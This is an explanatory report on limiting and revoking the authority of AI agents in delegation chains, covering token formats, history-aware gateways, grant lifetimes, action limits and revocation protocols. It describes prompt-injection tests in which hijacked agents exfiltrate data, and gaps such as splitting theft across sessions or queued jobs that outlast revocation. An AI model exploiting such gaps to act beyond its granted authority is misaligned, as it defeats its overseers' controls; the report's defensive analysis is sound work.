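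For a short-lived sub-agent, the orchestrator creates a new pair of keys and uses the public key as the sub-agent's name, so nobody has to register the sub-agent. The token usually lasts a few minutes. When the job is done, the sub-agent can add a final block to the token with a fingerprint of the result and the cost, but this block is only the sub-agent's own account unless someone else signs it too.

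Prakash tested the software with 100 attempts in which a child block added tools, raised the budget or extended the expiry beyond what its parent allowed. The software rejected all of them. Another experiment compared AIP with ordinary signed JWTs on six kinds of attack, with 100 attempts of each. In the expired-token test, the attacker presented a token 60 seconds after its expiry. AIP and the ordinary JWTs both rejected every attempt, so AIP's more elaborate design had no advantage in this test. AIP did better in the depth-limit test, where the first block allowed one delegation and an agent tried to make a second. AIP rejected all 100 attempts and the JWTs rejected none, because a plain JWT has no way to specify how many times agents may delegate.

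AIP rejected all 600 attempts, but repeating each attack 100 times adds little evidence, because a program that correctly refuses an expired token once will keep refusing it. The result shows that the software follows its own rules on six known attacks, which Prakash also chose.

The speed measurements are more useful. Prakash timed a complete delegation in which an orchestrator and a specialist agent each called Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. It took 2,749 ms on average. The two model calls took about 1,020 ms and 1,727 ms, while AIP's work took 2.351 ms, or 0.086% of the total, including 1.455 ms to check the token. Each delegation also adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token, which stays below 2.5 kilobytes even after five delegations. The part of a web request that holds the token is usually limited to 8 kilobytes.

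These figures come from ten runs on one computer. In real use, a service may have to fetch the first signer's public key from another organisation's website, and over a slow connection that could easily take longer than all of AIP's own calculations. Prakash also hasn't yet compared the protocol with a working OAuth system. Still, the margin is so wide that the cryptography is unlikely to be the main source of delay in a chain of agents.

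Someone who intercepts one of the protocol's tokens can use it until it expires, unless the connection itself prevents this. The protocol's first version also has no working system for revocation, so it relies on token lifetimes under an hour.

### Permission that depends on earlier actions

All the checks so far treat each request on its own, which is a problem for spending limits like AIP's. A token can limit an agent to 50 cents, but the service that checks the token doesn't add up what the agent has already spent. Prakash leaves that to the software that runs the agents.

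Ibrahim and Li move the conditions out of the token. In their framework, the authorization system stores each delegation as a relation with conditions attached and checks those conditions at every request. An employee could let an email agent read a mailbox only while the agent works inside the company network, and the permission would lapse as soon as the agent left it. These checks cover the agent's present circumstances, but not necessarily its earlier actions.

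Muruaga's *Bounded Agents*, from August 2026, describes a system that considers what agents have already done when deciding whether to allow a new action. Suppose a sub-agent may read confidential documents and may also send email outside the company. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the sub-agent leak the documents. A policy can forbid the combination. Every action goes through a gateway outside the model, and the gateway records the kinds of action the agents have taken in the current session. Under such a policy, once an agent has read a confidential document, the gateway refuses to send any email to outsiders for the rest of the session.

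The scope of a grant in this system has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted kinds of action A, the permitted classes of data D, and the forbidden combinations X. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the giver's scope with the scope set for the receiver's role:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The receiver gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, but every prohibition that appears in either. Prohibitions can therefore be added along a chain but never removed. Whatever the giver has already used also counts against the receiver's limits. If the session allows two irreversible transfers and the orchestrator has made one, the sub-agent can make at most one more.

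Before each action, the gateway checks six things. The agent must have a verified place in the chain. The action must be within the agent's scope and budget and must not complete a forbidden combination. The request must belong to this task, and a high-impact action needs a single-use approval. The system must be able to record the action, and the action must fit the purpose the user declared at the start.

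Muruaga tested this by having software insert the attacker's command after the agent's first legitimate step, as if the attacker had taken over the model completely, so the results didn't depend on whether a model would resist the attack. The test covered 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents. Without the gateway, attempts to send data out succeeded in 75 to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of attack and the setting, and with the gateway none succeeded. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that destroyed something, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulated something, such as a calendar or a scheduled payment.

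The protection depends heavily on the list of forbidden combinations. In another set of tests, InjecAgent, the complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of them succeeded. History did little to stop attacks that needed only one permitted action, and 60.4% of those still worked.

Across 949 combinations, agents also completed 8.6 percentage points fewer of their users' legitimate tasks when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and 13.9 points fewer when the gateway refused all of those actions. That loss is a much bigger drawback than the time the checks take, which was at most 0.24 ms in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle laptop.

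Short grants can also weaken this protection. The gateway clears its list when the session ends, and in Muruaga's tests an attacker succeeded by reading in one session and sending in the next. If every new 15-minute token also started a new session, an agent could read a password file at 10:14 and send it at 10:16. The gateway therefore has to tie the list to the task and keep it after the token expires. This also rules out a purely offline design, because every action has to go through the gateway. The gateway must also process simultaneous requests one at a time, so that two agents can't each carry out one action of a forbidden pair.

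### What agent protocols and NIST ask for

Many agents now connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and work with agents from other companies through Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP has adopted OAuth 2.1, a revised version of OAuth, for servers that require authorization. Prakash describes this authorization layer as optional and cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, which found about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication. Ibrahim and Li note that OAuth 2.1 leaves delegation and scope unchanged from the older version.

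A2A supports Token Exchange, according to Prakash, so an issuer can record the delegation chain in a token's nested "act" claims. The issuer may leave these claims out, but Prakash overstates the problem in writing that an exchanged token has no record of the original chain. Agents in A2A also write their own identity descriptions, which nobody has to verify. Zhou and Zhang, writing in November 2026, summarise both protocols as standardising broad scopes and the authentication of the two ends of a connection, which leaves finer limits on each delegated operation to other mechanisms.

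Besides short-lived credentials, NIST's August blog post recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. An agent that borrows the developer's token would not meet this recommendation. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on how organisations can avoid exposing tokens to attackers, and in October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the August series. Both blog posts are advice and don't oblige any protocol or company to adopt a particular kind of token.

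Developers therefore can't assume that MCP or A2A will enforce the two rules for child grants. They can set up the issuer to apply both rules at every exchange, which works with ordinary OAuth tokens as long as all the agents use that issuer. If the chain crosses into another company with its own issuer, the two companies have to either agree in advance to trust each other's tokens or use a format such as Biscuit that the receiving service can check with a public key.

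## How long should a grant last?

A grant should last about as long as the job it covers. If the agent is fast or could do serious damage, the grant should be shorter and the agent should have to renew it. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the usual lifetime of an OAuth access token as 15 to 60 minutes, and that of short-lived certificates, which programs use to prove their identity, as 5 to 15 minutes. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) argues that lifetimes of minutes suit people, who make about one request per second, but are much too long for agents.

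### Speed times lifetime

Suppose the issuer withdraws a grant, but neither the sub-agent nor the repository host is notified. The host then keeps accepting the token until it expires. If the sub-agent performs v actions per second and the token's lifetime is T seconds, the sub-agent can perform at most v × T actions after the withdrawal. This maximum applies when the withdrawal comes just after the token is issued. If the withdrawal comes at a random moment in the token's lifetime, the average is half that many actions, because half the lifetime remains on average.

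A person who performs one action per second with a 60-second token can perform at most 60 unauthorized actions. An agent that performs 100 per second can perform 6,000 with the same token. To hold the agent to 60 actions, the token would have to expire after 0.6 seconds.

A language model rarely chooses 100 actions per second. In Prakash's timings of a delegation between two agents, each model call took more than a second. But an agent can write a script that deletes files in a loop, and v is then the speed of the script. A large team can also act quickly, since 999 helpers that each perform one action per second together perform almost 1,000 per second under authority that came from one person.

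In the branch repair, the token remains valid for six minutes after the sub-agent finishes at 10:09. If the orchestrator revokes the token then but the host never receives the revocation, the sub-agent could still take 360 actions at one per second, or 36,000 at 100 per second. If the host tolerates a minute of clock error, the sub-agent could keep acting for another minute.

The bound also depends on what the sub-agent can create or start with the token. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that expiry works only if something checks every use of a credential, and if expiry also covers credentials derived from it and operations that a service has already accepted. If the sub-agent can use its six minutes to create a permanent access key, v × T is no longer a bound.

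### The Bureaucracy of Speed

Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity-software company Okta, published the paper in March 2026. It treats a token as a saved copy of a permission, which may be out of date. Computer processors have a similar problem. Each core keeps its own copies of values from memory, and when one core changes a value, the others have to stop using their old copies. Parakhin adapts four solutions from chip design to the withdrawal of permissions:

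- With immediate notice, the issuer sends a message to every holder as soon as it revokes a permission, and waits for them to confirm.
- With checking on use, the agent works from its saved permission and asks the issuer from time to time whether it is still valid.
- With a time limit, the permission expires after a fixed period.
- With an action limit, the permission allows n actions, after which the agent has to request a new one.

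Parakhin compared them in a simulation that advances in steps called ticks, which have no fixed length in real time. In the main scenario, one agent updates sales records at 100 actions per tick, and the issuer revokes its permission at the start. A message takes five ticks to arrive. The time limit is 60 ticks and the action limit is 50 actions. The name "checking on use" is misleading here, because the agent checks only every 23 ticks.

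A second scenario has ten agents at a bank, in a delegation chain up to three levels deep. They act slowly and at random, and the issuer revokes their permissions at tick 100. In the third, five agents suddenly speed up to 12 actions per tick, and monitoring software detects this and revokes their permissions. Parakhin ran each combination of scenario and strategy ten times. The table gives the average number of unauthorized actions.

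| Scenario | Immediate notice | Checking on use | Time limit | Action limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records, one fast agent | 500 | 2,400 | 6,000 | 50 |
| Bank, ten slow agents | 14.9 | 35.3 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Sudden burst, five agents | 108.0 | 10.8 | 2,950.8 | 16.0 |

The action limit works in the sales scenario because it caps the number of unauthorized actions, however fast the agent works. Suppose the agent has used k of its n actions when the issuer revokes the permission. It can perform n − k more before it has to request a new permission, which the issuer refuses. The agent therefore can't take more than n unauthorized actions.

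The sales scenario has no randomness, so all ten runs gave the same numbers, and anyone can calculate most of them from the settings. Five ticks of message delay at 100 actions per tick give 500 actions, and 60 ticks give 6,000. The simulation confirms that Parakhin's program follows the formulas, but it adds no evidence about real agents. Parakhin's prediction for checking on use is also inconsistent with the listed settings. It adds a message delay of one tick to the 23-tick interval to get 2,400 actions, but the listed delay is five ticks, which would give 2,800.

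### Is an action limit better than a short lifetime?

In the sales scenario, the time limit allowed 120 times as many unauthorized actions as the action limit, but this ratio comes from the limits that Parakhin chose. If an agent takes v actions per tick, a token that lasts n/v ticks gives the same bound as an action limit of n. At the scenario's rate of 100 actions per tick, a token that expired after half a tick would also have allowed 50 actions, and an action limit of 6,000 would have allowed as many as the 60-tick token.

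A time limit and an action limit that give the same protection also need equally frequent renewals. At 100 actions per tick, an honest agent with a 50-action limit has to renew 120 times in the 60 ticks that a single time-limited token would cover, so reducing exposure 120-fold requires 120 times as many renewals.

Parakhin puts the overhead of the action limit at 2%, because one action in 50 requires a renewal, but the overhead in time is much higher for the fast agent. It uses up its 50 actions in half a tick, and Parakhin assumes that a renewal takes one tick, so if the agent waits for each renewal, it spends two-thirds of its time waiting. It could wait less by requesting the next permission early, but then it would hold authority for more than 50 actions at once.

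The action limit did not come first in the other two scenarios. In the bank scenario, it came third, behind immediate notice and the time limit. The bank's 120-tick tokens had only 20 ticks left at revocation, which helped the time limit. In the burst scenario, checking on use did better than the action limit. The time limit did very badly there, but Parakhin had set it to 3,000 ticks in a 300-tick simulation, so no token could expire.

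The simulation illustrates an advantage of action limits, though it doesn't support Parakhin's general conclusion that agents faster than about ten actions per second should not hold time-limited credentials. An issuer can set an action limit without knowing how fast the agent will be. Suppose the issuer expects 100 actions per second and gives the token a half-second lifetime to allow 50. If an attacker hijacks the agent and runs it at 1,000 actions per second, the token allows 500, whereas an action limit would still allow 50. The right number of actions can also be easier to guess than the right number of minutes. For example, a branch repair should need one or two pushes, however long the sub-agent takes to find the fault.

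An action limit alone is weak when the agent is slow or has finished. If the sub-agent has two pushes left at 10:09 and the token has no expiry time, anyone who finds the token next month can still push twice. With both an action limit and an expiry time, the number of unauthorized actions is at most n or v × T, whichever is smaller.

Counting an agent's actions does not measure their harm. A single deletion may do serious harm, and one database command can remove one record or a million. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging actions within the action limit, and that an agent keeps whatever it read before losing access. For payments, a dollar limit is more useful than a limit on the number of payments.

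In Parakhin's simulation, the agent counts its own remaining actions and requests a renewal when the count reaches zero, but a hijacked agent could ignore the count. The service therefore has to keep the count instead, and if several services accept the same token, they need a shared counter. Having to contact that counter for every action removes much of the speed advantage of a token that each service can check on its own.

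Limits on individual agents also add up. Ten sub-agents with 50 actions each can perform 500. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user authorizes one purchase, but the orchestrator allows two purchasing agents to buy one item each, so they may buy two. To prevent this, the system can keep a central record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it. The system has to check that a purchase remains and reserve it in one indivisible step, or the agents could both reserve the last one.

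Retries complicate the count. If a purchase request times out, the shop may already have processed it, and a second attempt may buy a second item. Many services recognise a repeated request because it carries the same identifier. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may respond to the timeout with a new plan, such as splitting the order or using a different tool, so the new request no longer matches the old one. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

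Like a time limit, an action limit fails if the issuer approves every renewal. Kerberos, a login system for computer networks, has a partial remedy. According to *Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia*, a renewable Kerberos ticket has two expiry times, one for the current ticket and a final one that no renewal can pass. At each renewal, the issuer can also check a list of tickets reported stolen and refuse to renew those. If nobody reports the theft, only the final expiry time is certain to end the thief's access.

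### Weighing renewals against theft

In a simple model, the cost of renewal and the risk of theft determine how long a grant should last. The numbers used here are invented for illustration. Let c be the cost of one renewal in dollars, λ the number of thefts per second, and h the harm in dollars that a thief does per second with a working token.

An agent renews once every T seconds, so renewals cost c/T dollars per second. A thief who takes a token at a random moment has half its lifetime left on average, and does hT/2 dollars of harm. With λ thefts per second, theft costs λhT/2 dollars per second. The total cost per second is

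C(T) = c/T + λhT/2

A longer lifetime lowers the first term and raises the second. The slope of the total is −c/T² + λh/2, which is zero at

T = √(2c/(λh))

Suppose a renewal costs $0.001, thieves steal a token once every ten million seconds (about 116 days), and a thief does $1 of harm per second. Then T = √(0.002/0.0000001) = √20,000, or about 141 seconds. The next table gives the daily cost for this and other lifetimes.

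| Lifetime | Renewals | Theft | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $8.64 | $0.04 | $8.68 |
| 1 minute | $1.44 | $0.26 | $1.70 |
| 141 seconds | $0.61 | $0.61 | $1.22 |
| 5 minutes | $0.29 | $1.30 | $1.58 |
| 15 minutes | $0.10 | $3.89 | $3.98 |
| 1 hour | $0.02 | $15.55 | $15.58 |

An issuer doesn't need to find the best lifetime exactly, because one twice as long raises the total cost by only 25%. The square root in the formula also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. The theft rate is probably the hardest input to estimate, but if thefts are 100 times rarer than assumed, the best lifetime is only ten times longer, at about 24 minutes.

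If harm grows in proportion to the number of actions, an agent that is 100 times faster does 100 times as much harm per second (h), and its best grant lifetime is ten times shorter. It can still perform ten times as many actions after an unnoticed withdrawal. Keeping that number constant would require a lifetime 100 times shorter, but the model implies that the burden of the extra renewals would outweigh the harm they prevented.

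The best lifetime for a grant is much longer when a person has to approve each renewal, because renewal then costs more. If a minute of someone's attention costs $1, the best lifetime rises from 141 seconds to about 75 minutes. This is a reason to let software handle routine renewals and to involve people only where their judgement matters.

The most questionable assumption is that harm accrues steadily. If a thief does all the harm in the first second, for example by deleting a database, a stolen one-minute token causes nearly as much loss as a stolen one-hour token. Shortening the lifetime then adds renewals but prevents almost none of the harm.

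The model also assumes that the thief uses the token immediately, which underestimates the benefit of short lifetimes for tokens that leak into logs. The model leaves out several other things:

- The owner may notice the theft and revoke the token early.
- The thief may be able to renew the token.
- Work stops if the issuer is unavailable when a renewal is due.
- Frequent renewals may themselves create opportunities for theft.

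When a job is short, its length matters more than the formula. The nine-minute repair would need four tokens of 141 seconds each, but a single ten-minute token would avoid the three renewals and expire a minute after the work is done.

Permissions in the same grant can have different lifetimes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each permission have its own finite lifetime and that the system remove the permission when it expires. This fits the model well, because h differs between permissions. If misuse costs $0.01 per second for read access and $1 per second for write access, the best lifetimes are about 24 minutes and 141 seconds. An agent could then read for the whole job and request write access only when it has something to write.

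### Grants for long tasks

Suppose a sub-agent needs eight hours to move a company's records into a new database. A single eight-hour token is the simplest solution, but if the sub-agent's authority is withdrawn and the withdrawal goes unnoticed, the token still allows up to 28,800 actions at one per second. The orchestrator can reduce this risk in several ways.

With automatic renewal, the sub-agent gets a short-lived token, and software requests the next one before it expires. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) suggested this in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* as one way to make tokens revocable. Each token would last about five minutes, and the next renewal would fail if someone had revoked the grant. The eight-hour job would need 95 renewals. Five minutes is still long for a fast agent, because one that takes 100 actions per second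 could take 30,000 before its token expires.

Subramanian and Sengupta write that the scheme adds delay but is workable if transactions finish quickly. They don't measure the delay. As a rough guide, *SAGA* (2025), which describes a system for controlling how agents contact one another, reports an overhead of 0.165 seconds when one token covered ten requests. The two agents and the issuing server were on three different continents. If each renewal took that long, 95 of them would add about 16 seconds over eight hours. The sub-agent could avoid this wait by renewing each token shortly before it expires.

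Subramanian and Sengupta also consider alternatives to short lifetimes. A service could follow the chain of parent tokens at every request and refuse if anyone in the chain has withdrawn a grant. Revocation would take effect at the next request, but longer chains would take longer to check. Services could instead check each token against a cryptographic accumulator, a compact published value that changes when the issuer withdraws a token. They consider this useful but complex to manage. Since most services are already online, they think checking at each use is usually worth the delay.

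Automatic renewal often relies on single-use refresh tokens. According to *NEBULA* (2026), a specification for such tokens, they limit a thief's access to one access-token lifetime while the owner is active, because the owner's next renewal exposes the theft. *NEBULA* also describes what can go wrong when two processes use the same refresh token at the same moment. If the issuer doesn't handle the requests one at a time, it may create two valid series of tokens and lose the ability to detect theft in either. This could affect agents working in parallel.

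Deochake ties automatic renewal to the orchestrator. Every ten seconds, the orchestrator signs a short message called a heartbeat, and the sub-agent has to include a recent one in each proof of identity it sends to a service. The service checks the heartbeat with a public key and its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact an issuer. If the developer shuts down the orchestrator, all its sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but that assumes a one-hour OAuth token. Against a 15-minute token, the improvement would be about 22-fold. In tests with agents that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the scheme made tool calls take 0.71% longer.

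A heartbeat proves only that the orchestrator is still running. If an attacker hijacks the orchestrator without anyone noticing, the heartbeats continue and so does the access. A network fault, however, can cut off legitimate sub-agents while the orchestrator is working normally.

A grant can be renewed at checkpoints as the work progresses. In the database job, the orchestrator could let the sub-agent move one-tenth of the records, then check them before granting permission for the next tenth. If the results are bad, the orchestrator doesn't renew the grant, whereas a timer runs the same way whatever the results. However, the sub-agent has to wait for each check, and if a person does the checking, frequent requests may lead to careless approval. Each stage also needs its own time limit, in case the sub-agent never reaches the checkpoint.

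Subramanian and Sengupta include a checkpoint in their example of a holiday booking. A user gives an orchestrator a budget of $5,000, and the orchestrator lets a flight agent reserve seats worth up to $1,500 but not pay for them. Other agents reserve hotels and restaurants. The user then reviews the complete plan. If they approve it, the orchestrator revokes the permissions to reserve and issues new ones to pay, with more exact amounts. No agent can spend money before the review, however long the planning takes.

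A single-use grant permits one action, so if a withdrawal of authority goes unnoticed, each unused grant allows at most one more action. Requesting each grant from an issuer would be slow for a job with thousands of small steps. *Recursive Augmented Fernet (RAF) Token* (2023) describes a faster method, in which the holder gets a one-hour token and uses it to create a separate token for each command without contacting the issuer. In tests with more than one command per hour, this took 30 to 50% less time than making ordinary tokens that expire too quickly to be used twice. Someone who intercepts a one-command token can't use it for a different command. But anyone who steals the one-hour token can create new ones until it expires, so the method does little against an attacker who controls the agent.

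*SAGA* combines a time limit with an action limit. Each token has an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and the agent that receives the requests counts them, so a dishonest sender can't undercount them. If each token allows Q requests, a job of m requests needs m/Q tokens, rounded up, and the delay grows in proportion to the number of tokens. The receiving agent's owner also limits renewals by setting how many tokens another agent may obtain. If that limit is 15 and each token allows ten requests, the other agent can make 150 requests before it needs the owner to allow more.

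For the eight-hour job, the orchestrator could renew read access automatically every few minutes and renew write access after each batch is checked, with a limit on records per batch. Deleting the old database would need a single-use grant, which the orchestrator would issue only after checking the new database. A final deadline of perhaps ten hours would end all these permissions, even if the issuer receives no notice that the job is over.

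## What happens to work still running when a grant ends?

When a grant ends, services stop accepting its token, but work that began under the token can continue. Suppose that at 10:08, while its token is valid, the repair sub-agent asks the project's build service to run slow tests and then push the patch to the branch. The build service queues the job. At 10:10 the orchestrator finds a fault in the patch and rejects it, and at 10:15 the token expires. At 10:21 the queued job starts. The tests miss the fault, and the build service pushes the rejected patch. The repository host accepts the push because the build service uses its own token, which is still valid.

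Zhu and Wang use the word *carrier* for anything that can preserve, pass on or exercise authority. In nine minutes the sub-agent could leave several behind:

- a derived token, such as one that it obtained for a third agent, or an access key that it created on the host
- a queued message, such as the request to the build service
- a scheduled job, such as a nightly script that updates the branch
- a callback, which is an address that another service contacts when something happens, such as when a reviewer approves the patch
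- an operation that a service has already accepted, such as a reservation of test machines that starts at noon

The rule that a child grant can't outlast its parent covers only the derived token. The other items aren't grants, so they have no expiry time unless someone adds one. The v × T bound also doesn't cover the push at 10:21, because the host never checks the sub-agent's token for that push.

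### Cancelling, stopping and revoking

An orchestrator that wants to end the repair early can cancel the task, stop the sub-agent's process and revoke its token, but the work can still finish. A reply to the cancellation shows only that a service received the request. Stopping the process ends one program on one machine, and revoking the token withdraws one named credential. In a counterexample from Zhu and Wang, a remote worker completes the job after all three steps because a queue had already accepted the message. Likewise, if the orchestrator took all three steps at 10:11, the build service would still push the patch at 10:21.

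Cancellation can fail even without a queue or a second service. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The test programs contained no language model, so the results depended only on the frameworks. In one test, the caller cancelled the run while a tool was partway through an operation on a separate thread. In all five Python frameworks, the tool's side effect still happened after the caller saw the cancellation. The sixth framework, which runs on JavaScript, had the same fault with ordinary asynchronous code.

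Three of the Python frameworks did stop cleanly when Khan wrote the same tool as asynchronous code. Whether a cancellation works can therefore depend on the tool's code, which the orchestrator usually can't see.

Timeouts had similar problems. Three of the six frameworks let a side effect happen after the caller had received a timeout. Two of them had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished. The OpenAI software avoids the problem in one case by rejecting its time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

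These tests show that late effects can happen, but not how often. Khan ranks them below failures of human approval because a late effect is usually limited to the one operation in progress. A tool can reduce the risk by checking for cancellation while it works. On Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably, a tool that regularly reported its progress received the cancellation and changed nothing. The same tool without progress reports completed its change after the caller saw the cancellation.

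### What MCP and A2A promise

Under the timeout rules in the current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), released on 28 July 2026, an agent that gets no reply in time should cancel the request and stop waiting. Over HTTP, it cancels by closing the connection on which it expected the reply. Under a draft of the protocol's cancellation rules, servers should stop processing a cancelled request, but they may ignore the cancellation if they can't stop.

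Long jobs use a separate mechanism called tasks, in which the server returns an identifier and the agent checks progress later. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July version moved tasks out of the core protocol into an official extension. Under a draft of that extension, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a cancellation request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working after the acknowledgement, and it may end as completed.

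The draft also lets an agent delete all its information about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. This saves memory, but an orchestrator that deletes the task's identifier can no longer ask how the task ended. If the result matters, the orchestrator should keep the identifier and continue asking.

Each task can have a time limit, which is separate from the token's lifetime. In one of the draft's examples, the limit is an hour. A task created at 10:08 with that limit could remain until 11:08, although the sub-agent's token expires at 10:15. After the limit, the server may mark the task as failed and delete its record, but the draft doesn't require the server to stop the underlying work or undo it.

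According to Zhu and Wang, A2A's specification similarly provides for an attempt to cancel but doesn't guarantee that all the underlying work has ended. They consider this reasonable in both protocols because a remote service may already be too far along to cancel the work.

### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang's September 2026 paper describes a protocol for establishing that a withdrawn grant can cause no further changes, a state they call *root-scoped quiescence*. The *root* is the original grant, here the developer's permission to prepare the release, and *quiescence* means that no work that depends on it can still take effect. Each root has a counter called its *epoch*, and every action records the root and epoch that authorise it.

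Suppose the release grant is in epoch 7 and the developer withdraws it at 10:11.

1. **End the epoch.** A central ledger ends epoch 7 and moves the counter to 8. In the same step, it fixes the list of services that the old authority could have reached and the list of messages in transit between them. Issuers can no longer create or extend authority under epoch 7, but the build job is already in the queue and can still run.

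2. **Put a barrier at each service.** The repository host, the queue and the build service each start refusing actions that rely on epoch 7. They don't all do so at the same moment. If the host's barrier takes effect at 10:11:04, the host accepts a push at 10:11:02 and refuses one at 10:11:06. For the earlier push, it signs a receipt showing that the push came before the barrier in its own log. The protocol never compares the logs of different services by time, so their clocks don't have to agree.

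3. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message that one service hands to another has a unique identifier. It must have exactly one final outcome: the destination accepted it, a barrier refused it, or an enforced deadline passed.

4. **Combine the reports.** Each service signs a report on its barrier, its receipts and any work still open. A verifier combines the reports into a verdict.

The third step is necessary because separate reports can all be true and still miss something. The queue can report that it is empty just after sending the build job, while the build service reports that it is empty just before receiving it. Let T be the identifiers that the ledger listed at the start, S those that services report sending, and R those with a final outcome. The verifier requires

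S = T = R

Each identifier must also appear only once in the sending records and only once in the outcome records. Comparing identifiers is safer than comparing totals, because a lost message and a duplicate could leave the totals equal.

The verdict is *quiescent* if every service has its barrier, every relevant action from before the barrier has a receipt, and every message and job is accounted for. It is *not quiescent* if the reports show that something, such as an open job, can still act. It is *indeterminate* if evidence is missing or contradictory. If there is evidence of an open job and other evidence is missing, the verdict is *not quiescent*. Waiting longer never changes a verdict of *not quiescent* or *indeterminate* to *quiescent*.

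A quiescent verdict doesn't undo anything. The push at 10:11:02 stays on the branch, and if it was harmful, somebody has to reverse it separately.

### Tests and assumptions

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 cases on a local computer. In the central comparison, a separate worker process scheduled a change, confirmed that it had received a cancellation, and then tried to make the change. Two other cases tested whether a barrier survived a restart and whether it stopped a process with out-of-date information.

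| Control | Runs | Late change |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and end of epoch, no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, end of epoch and barrier | 2 | Rejected in both |
| End of epoch and barrier, then a restart | 1 | Rejected |
| End of epoch and barrier, with a process that opened the ledger earlier | 1 | Rejected |

In the second row, ending the epoch stopped the issuer from granting new authority, but the scheduled change still went through. In the third row, the same change failed because the service itself rejected it.

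All 17 cases gave the expected outcome, and a separately written checker agreed with each result. The checker also rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered to hide a violation. But they wrote the cases and the expected outcomes themselves, and the "changes" were harmless entries in a local file. The tests support the design's logic but don't show how it would perform with real services.

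The protocol's assumptions are hard to meet. The list of services must be complete, and every change must pass through a barrier. If the sub-agent found a database password in a configuration file and nobody had put that database on the list, the protocol could return a verdict of quiescent while a script kept deleting records. The protocol also assumes that the ledger survives crashes, that nobody can forge a signature, and that services report their own records correctly.

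Some services offer neither a barrier nor a complete list of their open work, so a verifier may be unable to tell from outside whether a late change is still pending. In that case the correct verdict is "indeterminate", and no verifier could do better. Since cancellation in MCP and A2A doesn't include such a barrier, an orchestrator that used the protocol today would probably get this verdict often.

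### Stopping too much

The opposite error is to stop work that another valid grant supports. Suppose a long-running test agent works on the developer's release under root A and on a colleague's demonstration site under root B. The developer withdraws A. If the system revokes everything below A, it shuts down the test agent and the colleague's tests fail. If the system leaves the agent running, the agent might finish the cancelled release job because it still has authority under B.

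Zhu and Wang record, for each job, the smallest sets of roots that are enough to authorise it, and which set the job is using. A job with the sets {A} and {B} needs only one of the two grants. When A ends, the job can continue if the system switches it to B in a single recorded step. The system must make a new authorisation decision, B must be current, and the job can't become broader. A job with the single set {A, B} needs both grants, so it can't continue without A.

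In the tests, the program let a job continue under the current epoch of B after A ended, and it refused a job that needed both roots but presented only B. These records would be excessive for a sub-agent that has one root and exists for one repair, but they are more useful for agents that many people share.

### Revocation along a delegation chain

Withdrawing an orchestrator's grant should also end any grants the orchestrator has passed to sub-agents. Parakhin models this process as an intermediate state that lasts until every sub-agent has confirmed the withdrawal. Unauthorised actions can accumulate during this state, so modelling the withdrawal as instantaneous underestimates the damage.

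The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops login standards, calls revocation in delegation chains a "largely unsolved" problem in its white paper on agents and identity. It considers the problem worse when agents narrow tokens offline, because there is no clear way to pass a revocation down the chain immediately. Zhu and Wang's protocol doesn't resolve this case because it requires every new delegation to go through the issuer.

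The token's format can make a grant easier to withdraw. A macaroon that begins "token 4711" keeps that opening however many restrictions later holders add. A host that refuses every macaroon with that opening therefore cuts off all the agents that received the token down the chain, including those the issuer doesn't know about. The withdrawal still has to reach every host that accepts the token, and it also stops agents whose work somebody may want to keep.

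The OpenID Foundation suggests sending notice of a withdrawn grant through its Shared Signals Framework, a standard way for one service to notify others of security events in nearly real time. It also recommends action limits in case the notice arrives late.

In October 2026, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, examined what happens after such a notification arrives. They divide revocation into six stages, numbered C0 to C5:

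| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the withdrawal |
| C1 | The notification is in the sending queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the old permission |
| C5 | No forbidden change has occurred during a stated period |

A *gateway* here is a checkpoint that sits in front of a tool and keeps its own copy of agents' permissions. The researchers set up eight gateways on a cloud network. Keycloak, an open-source login server, used Shared Signals to send notices of withdrawn permissions to two receivers, which each passed them to four gateways. The researchers then blocked the connection from one receiver to its four gateways and left everything else working.

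That receiver acknowledged and stored every withdrawal, so the sender had good reason to think delivery had succeeded. Its four gateways still accepted all 112 calls assigned to them, and each call changed a file or a database. The other four gateways refused all 113 of theirs. When the researchers restored the connection, all eight gateways refused every call.

Just under half the calls got through because the blocked receiver served half the gateways. Thirty rounds on each of two separately built networks gave identical counts, which confirms that the set-up was reliable. Neither result shows how often revocation fails in practice.

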